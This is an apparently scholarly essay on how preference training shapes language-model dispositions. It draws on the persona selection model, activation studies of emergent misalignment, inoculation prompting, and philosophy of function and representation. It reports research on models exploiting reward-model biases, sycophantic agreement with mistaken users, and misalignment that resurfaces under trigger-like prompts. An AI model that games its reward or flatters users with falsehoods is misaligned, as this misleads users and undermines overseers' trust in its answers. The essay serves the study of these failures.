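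The account does not settle whether training favors the character that aims at truth or the one that aims at acceptability. Both would give the same answers to the rated prompts, so training leaves their relative weights unchanged. On this account, those starting weights come from the pretraining text.

Some of the best evidence comes from studies of models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Marks and colleagues point out that it is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature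 produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They searched a million web documents for the text behind these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

These interventions show that the features can cause misaligned behaviour, but not that they represent a whole character. Li and colleagues argue against that reading. They found that a model's harmfulness after fine-tuning depended on distance from the training data, but this was not so when they prompted a model to act out an evil persona. The internal direction associated with misalignment also varied with the dataset. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction, compared with −0.04 for those from medical advice and insecure code.

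This is good evidence against a single evil persona that training activates in every context. It is weaker evidence against the persona selection model, which allows the character to vary with context. But a theory that permits a different character in every context rules out very little. To test the model properly, someone would have to state in advance which traits go together in the pretraining text, then check whether those are the traits that spread.

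Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the account covers. One of their observations doesn't fit a model that merely predicts text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless task and a dangerous one. The model continued the message with the result that led to the harmless task 88 per cent of the time, and with the other result 1 per cent of the time. Before post-training, the same model was usually close to even across many versions of the test. So preferences that post-training gave the assistant seem to affect what the model writes in other people's voices. Marks and colleagues add that methods for looking inside networks may be best at finding features left over from pretraining, which would bias the evidence towards the account. They also think the account may become less accurate as developers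 put more resources into post-training.

### Behaviour and motive

One objection to attributing character to a model is that behaviour underdetermines motive. A model that gives true answers might have a disposition to be truthful, a disposition to please or a large collection of separate habits, and any finite set of its answers is consistent with all three.

Marks and colleagues give a good example, though they use it for another purpose. If a developer trains a model to answer questions knowledgeably but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, the model might play a well-informed character who lies about the Olympics. Or, whenever the Olympics come up, it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The denials would be word for word the same, but only the first character would be lying.

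The objection holds for the rated prompts but is weaker for other prompts. In the example, the developer could ask about something else that happened in 2024 in the same conversation. Such a test rules out some explanations but doesn't establish a single one. For many purposes this is enough, because developers need to know how the model will behave in situations they haven't tried, and they can predict this without deciding whether a disposition counts as a motive.

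Sam Marks and colleagues used this strategy in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents describing biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit only some of these biases, but it also exploited others that training had never rewarded it for exploiting. A disposition to do whatever reward models score highly would explain this better than a set of separate habits.

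The researchers made up these biases instead of deriving them from human preferences, and they used documents to tell the model what the biases had in common. The experiment shows that a model can acquire a general disposition to satisfy its reward model, and that tests on unrewarded cases can reveal it. It doesn't show how often this happens when a model has to infer what raters like from ratings alone.

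### Changing the prompt instead of the response

If the same response can strengthen different dispositions, developers should be able to influence which one it strengthens without changing the response. Inoculation prompting, which two groups introduced in 2025, does this by adding a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. Developers then use the model without that request.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a case much like that of truth and acceptability. They trained a small Gemma model on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always proposed a correct solution. The target response praised the user, agreed and then worked through the problem, so agreeing with the user and being correct coincided throughout the training data. After training, the model also tended to agree with users whose solutions were wrong.

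The researchers added a statement to the training prompts that the user was correct and left the responses unchanged. Most versions of the statement reduced this sycophancy, usually with a small loss of mathematical accuracy. A model that agrees after reading that the user is right may only be using the information in the prompt, so the example does less to train it to agree with users in general.

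Surprisingly, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly failed to reduce agreement with wrong answers. This suggests that the same responses had strengthened separable dispositions to agree and to praise.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give a cleaner demonstration with easily recognised traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers always written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts had no added instruction, the model later used both on unrelated questions. When they included "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English but often kept the capitals. An instruction about capitals had the opposite effect. So although the two traits always appeared together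 in the training responses, the model could later show only one of them, because the training prompts had accounted for the other.

The method also reduces emergent misalignment. When Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompts, models still learned to write insecure code but showed much less misalignment elsewhere. The persona selection model can explain this. In the earlier calculation, if the user had asked for insecure code and both programmers were equally likely to supply it, the malicious programmer's weight would have stayed at 10 per cent. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model generally.

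But the disposition may remain. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models could become misaligned again when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt said the opposite. Diluting harmful data had a similar result. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20 per cent were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a prompt described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

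All these inoculation experiments trained models to imitate fixed responses, with no raters. In preference training, the analogous method would be to instruct the model to please the rater during training and remove the instruction afterwards. This might not work as well, because the instruction would also change which responses the model wrote and the raters saw.

### Evidence from closer to human feedback

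Little of the evidence comes from training that used human feedback, and it mostly concerns what such training fails to remove. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) applied RLHF to a model that was already misaligned, and found that the misalignment remained in some contexts. The model had become misaligned by learning to cheat on programming tasks, a result that Anthropic's *The persona selection model* also describes. The misalignment therefore did not come from raters' preferences, but we would expect it to remain in some contexts if raters can't distinguish a model that behaves well generally from one that behaves well only on the kind of prompts they rate.

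Dubiński and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used imitation to repair models trained on insecure code. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, the models could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers when asked to format their output as a Python string. The prompts came from Anthropic's human preference collection, but GPT-4.1 wrote the responses, and the training used no human ratings.

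The clearest case from a commercial product is less alarming. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in late 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026), the company's account of its investigation, reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the uses of the word.

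OpenAI had trained that personality with a reward for playful, nerdy style. Its researchers compared responses to the same problems and found that, in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked, this reward tended to give higher scores to those mentioning goblins or gremlins. This establishes selection of creature words but doesn't quite establish selection for them, because the responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI says both that it unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures and that it rewarded a playful style, with some of the rewarded examples happening to contain the words. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the response again would show whether the word itself raised the score.

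The spread of creature words such as "goblin" beyond the Nerdy personality is the better evidence that shared weights carried the trait along. The reward for nerdy style applied only when the prompt asked for that personality, so it can't have favoured creature words in other responses. Yet as these words became more common under that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

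The goblins probably spread through reused text as well as shared weights. OpenAI uses text from its models as examples for later training, and it found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures even more often than its predecessor. Reusing text this way literally copies successful text from one model to the next, which standard preference training does not do.

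OpenAI doesn't say whether people's ratings contributed to the Nerdy reward. In 2025 the company described its reinforcement learning as using "reward signals from a variety of sources" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The goblins show that, in a model that millions of people use, a rewarded habit can spread beyond the setting in which developers rewarded it. They don't show that human raters started the habit.

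To find out whether human ratings of true answers strengthen truthfulness or a disposition to please, researchers would need to vary the ratings. They could train one model on ratings of conversations in which the user is always right, and another on the same number of ratings that also cover mistaken users, given by raters who know the answers and are not the users. They would then test both models with mistaken users on subjects absent from the training of either model. If only the first model agreed with the users' mistakes, its ratings had been compatible with both dispositions, and training had strengthened the disposition to please. If neither model agreed, something in the base model had favoured truthfulness before training on the ratings began.

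## Whether a selected disposition has a function

People say that hearts are for pumping blood and not for making a noise, although every heart does both. We can also ask what a trained model's dispositions are for. If preference training has made a model agree with its users more often, agreement may be the disposition's function, or only a by-product of something else that raters liked.

### From causes of success to functions

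In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. Hearts both pump blood and thump, but only pumping is their function, since they are there because they pump blood. Wright meant the formula to cover artefacts as well as organs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes two problems with Wright's account of function. The first condition requires a trait to produce the effect that is its function, so a diseased heart that can't pump seems to have no pumping function to fail at. The second condition, that the trait is there because it produces the effect, counts too many effects as functions. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip continues because it lets current run through him, but nobody would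 call that its function. Wright conceded the point and later required the effect to be a "virtue", which for natural selection means an adaptive effect.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied functions to selection. In 1991, Neander defined an organ's function as whatever organs of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused selection to favour the genes for those organs. Philosophers call this a selected-effect function. Because it depends on what earlier hearts did, a heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping and counts as malfunctioning.

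Sober defines an adaptation similarly. A trait is an adaptation for doing something if it evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because having it caused organisms to do that thing. The second condition specifies why there was selection for the trait. We could know that there was selection for long answers without knowing which effect of their length earned the reward.

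A trait that was selected for can later lose its function. Emus have small wings that no longer have the function of flight, although selection favoured their ancestors' forelimbs for flying. Some philosophers therefore hold that only recent selection gives a trait its function. Sober's definition of "selection for" concerns how the trait evolved, so it doesn't require the trait to be useful now. A model's habit could persist in the same way as the emu's wings. If raters reward long answers in the first round of training but raters in later rounds don't care about length, the model might still write long answers.

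Neander wrote her definition for organisms, but other philosophers, including Garson in the theory described earlier, hold that learning can also create functions. On this view, a disposition's function is whatever effect led to the rewards that caused training to strengthen the disposition.

### Length, accuracy and agreement

The same behaviour can have different functions, or none, depending on its history.

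| Disposition | Why training strengthened it | Selected-effect function |
|---|---|---|
| Writing at length | Accurate answers happened to be long | None |
| Writing at length | The reward model gave points for length | Producing long text |
| Writing at length | Working through problems led to right answers | Reaching right answers |
| Answering accurately | Raters checked the claims | Giving true answers |
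| Agreeing with users | Raters liked agreement | Agreeing |
| Agreeing with users | Agreeable answers were also politer, and raters liked politeness | None |

Observing that the model writes long answers isn't enough to tell the first three histories apart. The evidence on human raters fits the fifth row better than the sixth, because agreement still predicted the raters' choices after statistical controls, but it doesn't rule out the sixth.

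On a selected-effects account, the disposition to say what the rater will accept has the function of producing true answers in the previous section's example, where raters knew every answer and rewarded only true ones. Training strengthened the disposition because it produced true answers. When the model later agrees with a user who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, the disposition fails to perform its function, even though it works just as it did in training. Similarly, if a frog's snapping is for catching flies, it fails to perform its function when the frog snaps at a pellet. A function therefore explains why a disposition is there but is a poor guide to what the disposition will do in new situations.

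### What the developers meant and what the ratings rewarded

Artefacts can also have functions because of what people intend. A computer's trackpad is for moving the cursor because somebody designed it to do that. A language model has both designers and a selection history, and the two can give it different functions.

Suppose a developer wants an accurate assistant and tells raters to prefer accurate answers, but the raters often choose agreeable ones instead. The finished model then endorses a user's false belief. We could say that the model is malfunctioning, or that it is doing what training selected it to do.

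The case for malfunction starts with the developer's purpose in collecting ratings, which was to make the model accurate. Choosing a poor means to that end doesn't change the end. If a factory's test equipment is wrong and passes thermometers that read two degrees too high, the thermometers are still faulty. OpenAI treated the flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o as a fault and withdrew the update. An engineer might object that a product built faithfully to a bad design isn't malfunctioning, because nothing in it has broken. But that only changes what we call the failure, since the model still doesn't do what its makers meant it to do.

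On the other view, a sycophantic model is not malfunctioning. An organ malfunctions when it can't do what earlier organs of its type were selected for doing. Agreeing responses were selected because they agreed, and the sycophantic model does agree. This description is also useful for prediction, because it implies that another round of the same ratings would strengthen the disposition, whereas calling it a malfunction might suggest that more training would repair it.

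Wright's electrified pole is a difficulty for this second answer, because the man's grip also persists through its own effect. Someone who accepts Wright's amendment would have to argue that earning reward is a virtue in a response, as being adaptive is in an organ. Someone who bases function on selection can reply more simply that agreeing responses outcompeted other responses, whereas the man's grip didn't outcompete other grips.

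Both answers can be true if they concern different things. A breeder might want dogs that will guard sheep, but breed only from the loudest barkers. After some generations the dogs bark at everything, so the shepherd stops coming out to look. Their barking does what the breeding selected for, but they are bad guard dogs. Similarly, the disposition to agree can perform its selected function while the assistant as a whole fails at the job its developers gave it.

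This is the best of the three answers, provided that we specify which thing and which standard. It also distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy that need different remedies. If raters rewarded agreement, the sycophancy performs its selected function, and developers have to change the ratings or the reward. If raters rewarded only accuracy and the sycophancy came from shared weights, the model fails by both standards. The same raters might correct the sycophancy if developers gave them conversations to judge in which the user is mistaken.

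Saying that a disposition's function is to produce agreement doesn't excuse the disposition. Philosophers who defend selected-effect functions usually hold that a function sets only a descriptive standard and implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

### What the raters are there to do

What counts as failure also depends on why developers asked raters for their judgements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can have, called extension, evidence and authority.

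In the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgements to cases the designers don't have time to consider. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT. OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they chose raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them, with a threshold of 75 per cent. A rater who chooses an agreeable falsehood has done the job correctly if the designers would have chosen it too. Otherwise, the rater has made a mistake, which the designers are free to overrule.

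That last result seems wrong if the designers want the truth but are misinformed. Coyne allows that designers may prefer raters to track an objective standard, in which case they should choose raters who are good at tracking it rather than at imitating the designers.

In the evidence model, a rater's judgement is a reason to believe something, and designers would be irrational to ignore it. It may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a claim is true, or about what a community believes or prefers. A vote for an agreeable falsehood is misleading evidence about the facts, even if the designers share the error, but it may be accurate evidence about preferences, because people may like agreement. The developers' mistake would then be to treat evidence of what people like as evidence of what is true.

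Coyne puts Anthropic's early work on preference training under this model. Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and didn't filter the workers by how often they agreed with its researchers. In the resulting dataset, HH-RLHF, raters tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Since Anthropic had largely let the raters define helpfulness, they weren't departing from a company definition when they chose those responses.

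In the authority model, the raters' choices count because of who the raters are. Like a small legislature, they can settle how a system should behave without claiming to have found the correct answer. If they want a warm and encouraging assistant, an assistant that behaves that way isn't failing, even if its designers would have preferred a blunt one.

Coyne holds that raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population, and probably only if the designers consent to be bound by their choices. A single paid annotator therefore lacks it, and so do users who click a thumbs-up button, because they select themselves. No group of raters, however representative, can make it true that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Coyne mainly recommends that developers split rating into separate dimensions and choose a suitable model for each. Raters could then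 have authority over tone, for example, but only supply evidence about accuracy.

The same choices lead to the same updates whether raters are extending the designers' judgement, supplying evidence or exercising authority. The raters' role can therefore change the verdict on a sycophantic model by changing the standard for judging it, but it does not change what training selected for.

In practice the standard is often unclear. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could take this to mean company policy, the community's standards or the rater's own. He calls the resulting mixture of judgements fragmentation. This fragmentation weakens the argument that a sycophantic model is malfunctioning, because that argument assumes the developers had a definite purpose and communicated it.

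Coyne also warns about misattribution, in which a company presents its raters as independent but keeps much of the control. Responsibility for harmful outputs may then seem to shift from the company to the raters. A developer who explained sycophancy by saying that users rewarded it would be open to this criticism, since the developer chose to train on their clicks.

### Whether a model's internal states can be about the world

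Many philosophers of mind also use selected-effect functions to explain how a state inside an animal can represent something outside it. For example, evolution selected some neurons in the visual cortex because they carried information about edges. These neurons therefore have the function of detecting edges, and one that fires when no edge is present misrepresents the scene. Philosophers call theories of this kind teleosemantic.

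Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply such theories to language models. A model computes with lists of numbers called vectors, and developers may have trained it on nothing but text, so it isn't obvious how anything inside it could be about uranium or dogs rather than about patterns of words. Their argument has four main steps:

1. An internal state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing, and if selection or learning gave it the function of carrying that information.
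2. People who live in the world write the training text, so a model that learns from it is connected, indirectly, to the things they write about.
3. Preference training can reward factual accuracy, which depends on how the world is and not only on how words go together.
4. Some internal states persist through this training because the information they carry helps the model to give accurate answers.

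These states therefore have the function of carrying information about the world, and so represent it. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't conclude that models have minds or understand language.

They defend the second step by pointing out that people also rely on indirect connections. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it. The argument also doesn't require models to be reliable. A model that sometimes invents facts can still have states whose function is to track facts, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood.

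The third and fourth steps depend entirely on history, as one of their thought experiments shows. They imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained model. It would write the same answers, but they hold that its states would represent nothing, because no selection gave them a function. Many readers will find this hard to accept, and it is a reason to doubt teleosemantics in general. Anyone who accepts the theory will expect this result, however, since philosophers have long discussed the equivalent case of a human duplicate that lightning creates in a swamp.

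The philosopher Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is too marginal to make a system's states be about something, since models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't settle whether its states represent anything. Simple organisms have states that represent things, and a complex system could produce impressive text without any. This is a good reply, because a small amount of training can still determine what counts as success.

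*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes a similar view of preference training, in effect using Sober's distinction. On this account, pretraining strengthens a disposition to continue text in probable ways, with appropriate answers at best a fortunate side effect, whereas preference training tends to select against inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) instead treats fine-tuning as further training in token prediction, with human feedback helping to determine the correct completion. But this confuses what a model produces with what earns it reward. A model still produces tokens after preference training, but it was rewarded for the whole response, not for matching the next word of a document.

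### Facts or people's beliefs about them

A stronger challenge is that preference training changes what a model's states are for but doesn't direct them towards the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for ICML 2026, argues that current models have serious difficulty meeting the requirement of a suitable selection history. It concludes that a pretrained model's features represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects representation towards the beliefs people express in texts and annotations.

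The earlier example of the library's opening date supports this conclusion for claims that raters can't check. If an internal state helped the model match the rater's expectations, the model would earn the same reward whatever the true date was.

Even fairly good raters can favour a state that tracks their beliefs. Suppose raters have the right belief on 90 per cent of questions and always reward the answer they believe. A disposition that uses information about the facts earns a point on 90 per cent of questions, and one that uses information about the raters' beliefs earns a point on all of them. With a tilt strength of 2, the exact solution raises the ratio of the second disposition to the first by about 9 per cent. If the raters had an answer key, the ratio wouldn't change.

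But truth also causes reward when raters can check a claim, so the conclusion is too sweeping if it applies to all fine-tuning. Schoolchildren learn geography from teachers who mark answers according to their own beliefs, but we don't usually say the children's thoughts are about their teachers' beliefs rather than Australia. Coelho Mollo and Millière's point about uranium suggests the same reply. They also think worries about exactly which content a state has are misguided once we treat theories of representation as scientific explanations.

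The comparison with schoolchildren is limited because a child can also travel, look at things and find out that the teacher was wrong. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) argues that teleosemantics gained its credibility from creatures without language, which selection favoured for grounded activities such as feeding and fleeing. Language models, he says, succeed by linguistic adequacy, and their selection history is connected to the world only through human raters.

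Using ratings to explain meaning raises a related problem. Teleosemantic theories are meant to explain how anything comes to be about anything else, so the selection they appeal to can't depend on thoughts that are already about something. Raters' choices do depend on such thoughts. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they don't claim that models have the most basic kind of representation. They argue that a state can acquire its meaning through people and still have that meaning without anyone interpreting it. So ratings may help to explain how a model's states came to be about the world, but they can't explain how meaning arose from things that had none.

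Some training, such as rewarding code that passes automatic tests, doesn't depend on raters' beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough in restricted domains. They cite a model trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. It developed an internal record of the board, and when researchers changed a disc in that record from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to match. This is evidence against the claim that pretrained models represent only word statistics, although Othello has fixed rules, unlike most conversation. In a 2026 Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière add the example of models that control robots, where training selects some states because they help the system change its surroundings successfully.

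*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can be competent about the world, at least in the sense of understanding it, without having states directed at it. If so, a model could give good advice about uranium even if its states' only function were to track what people believe about uranium. We would then expect its advice to be unreliable mainly where those beliefs are wrong.

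Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, treats language models as models in the scientific sense, like a map or a simulation. He argues that they represent a class of appropriate linguistic production that their makers constructed, and don't directly represent the world. This fits well with Coyne's extension model, in which raters help spread the makers' idea of a good answer. But what a whole system represents to its users is a separate question from what a state inside it represents.

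The dispute over whether a sycophantic model misrepresents the facts parallels the dispute over whether it malfunctions. Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model says that it is. If the state behind the answer has the function of tracking the facts, it has misrepresented them. If its function is to track the user's beliefs, it has worked correctly and would misrepresent only if the user believed something else. A sycophantic model could have both kinds of state, because it needs information about the user's opinion to agree with it and may also contain information about the correct answer.

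Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility in their post that a model's states represent things for which people have no concepts. For example, training might select a state because it tracks some combination of plausibility, tone and truth that predicts reward. Such a state would represent neither the fact nor the rater's belief.
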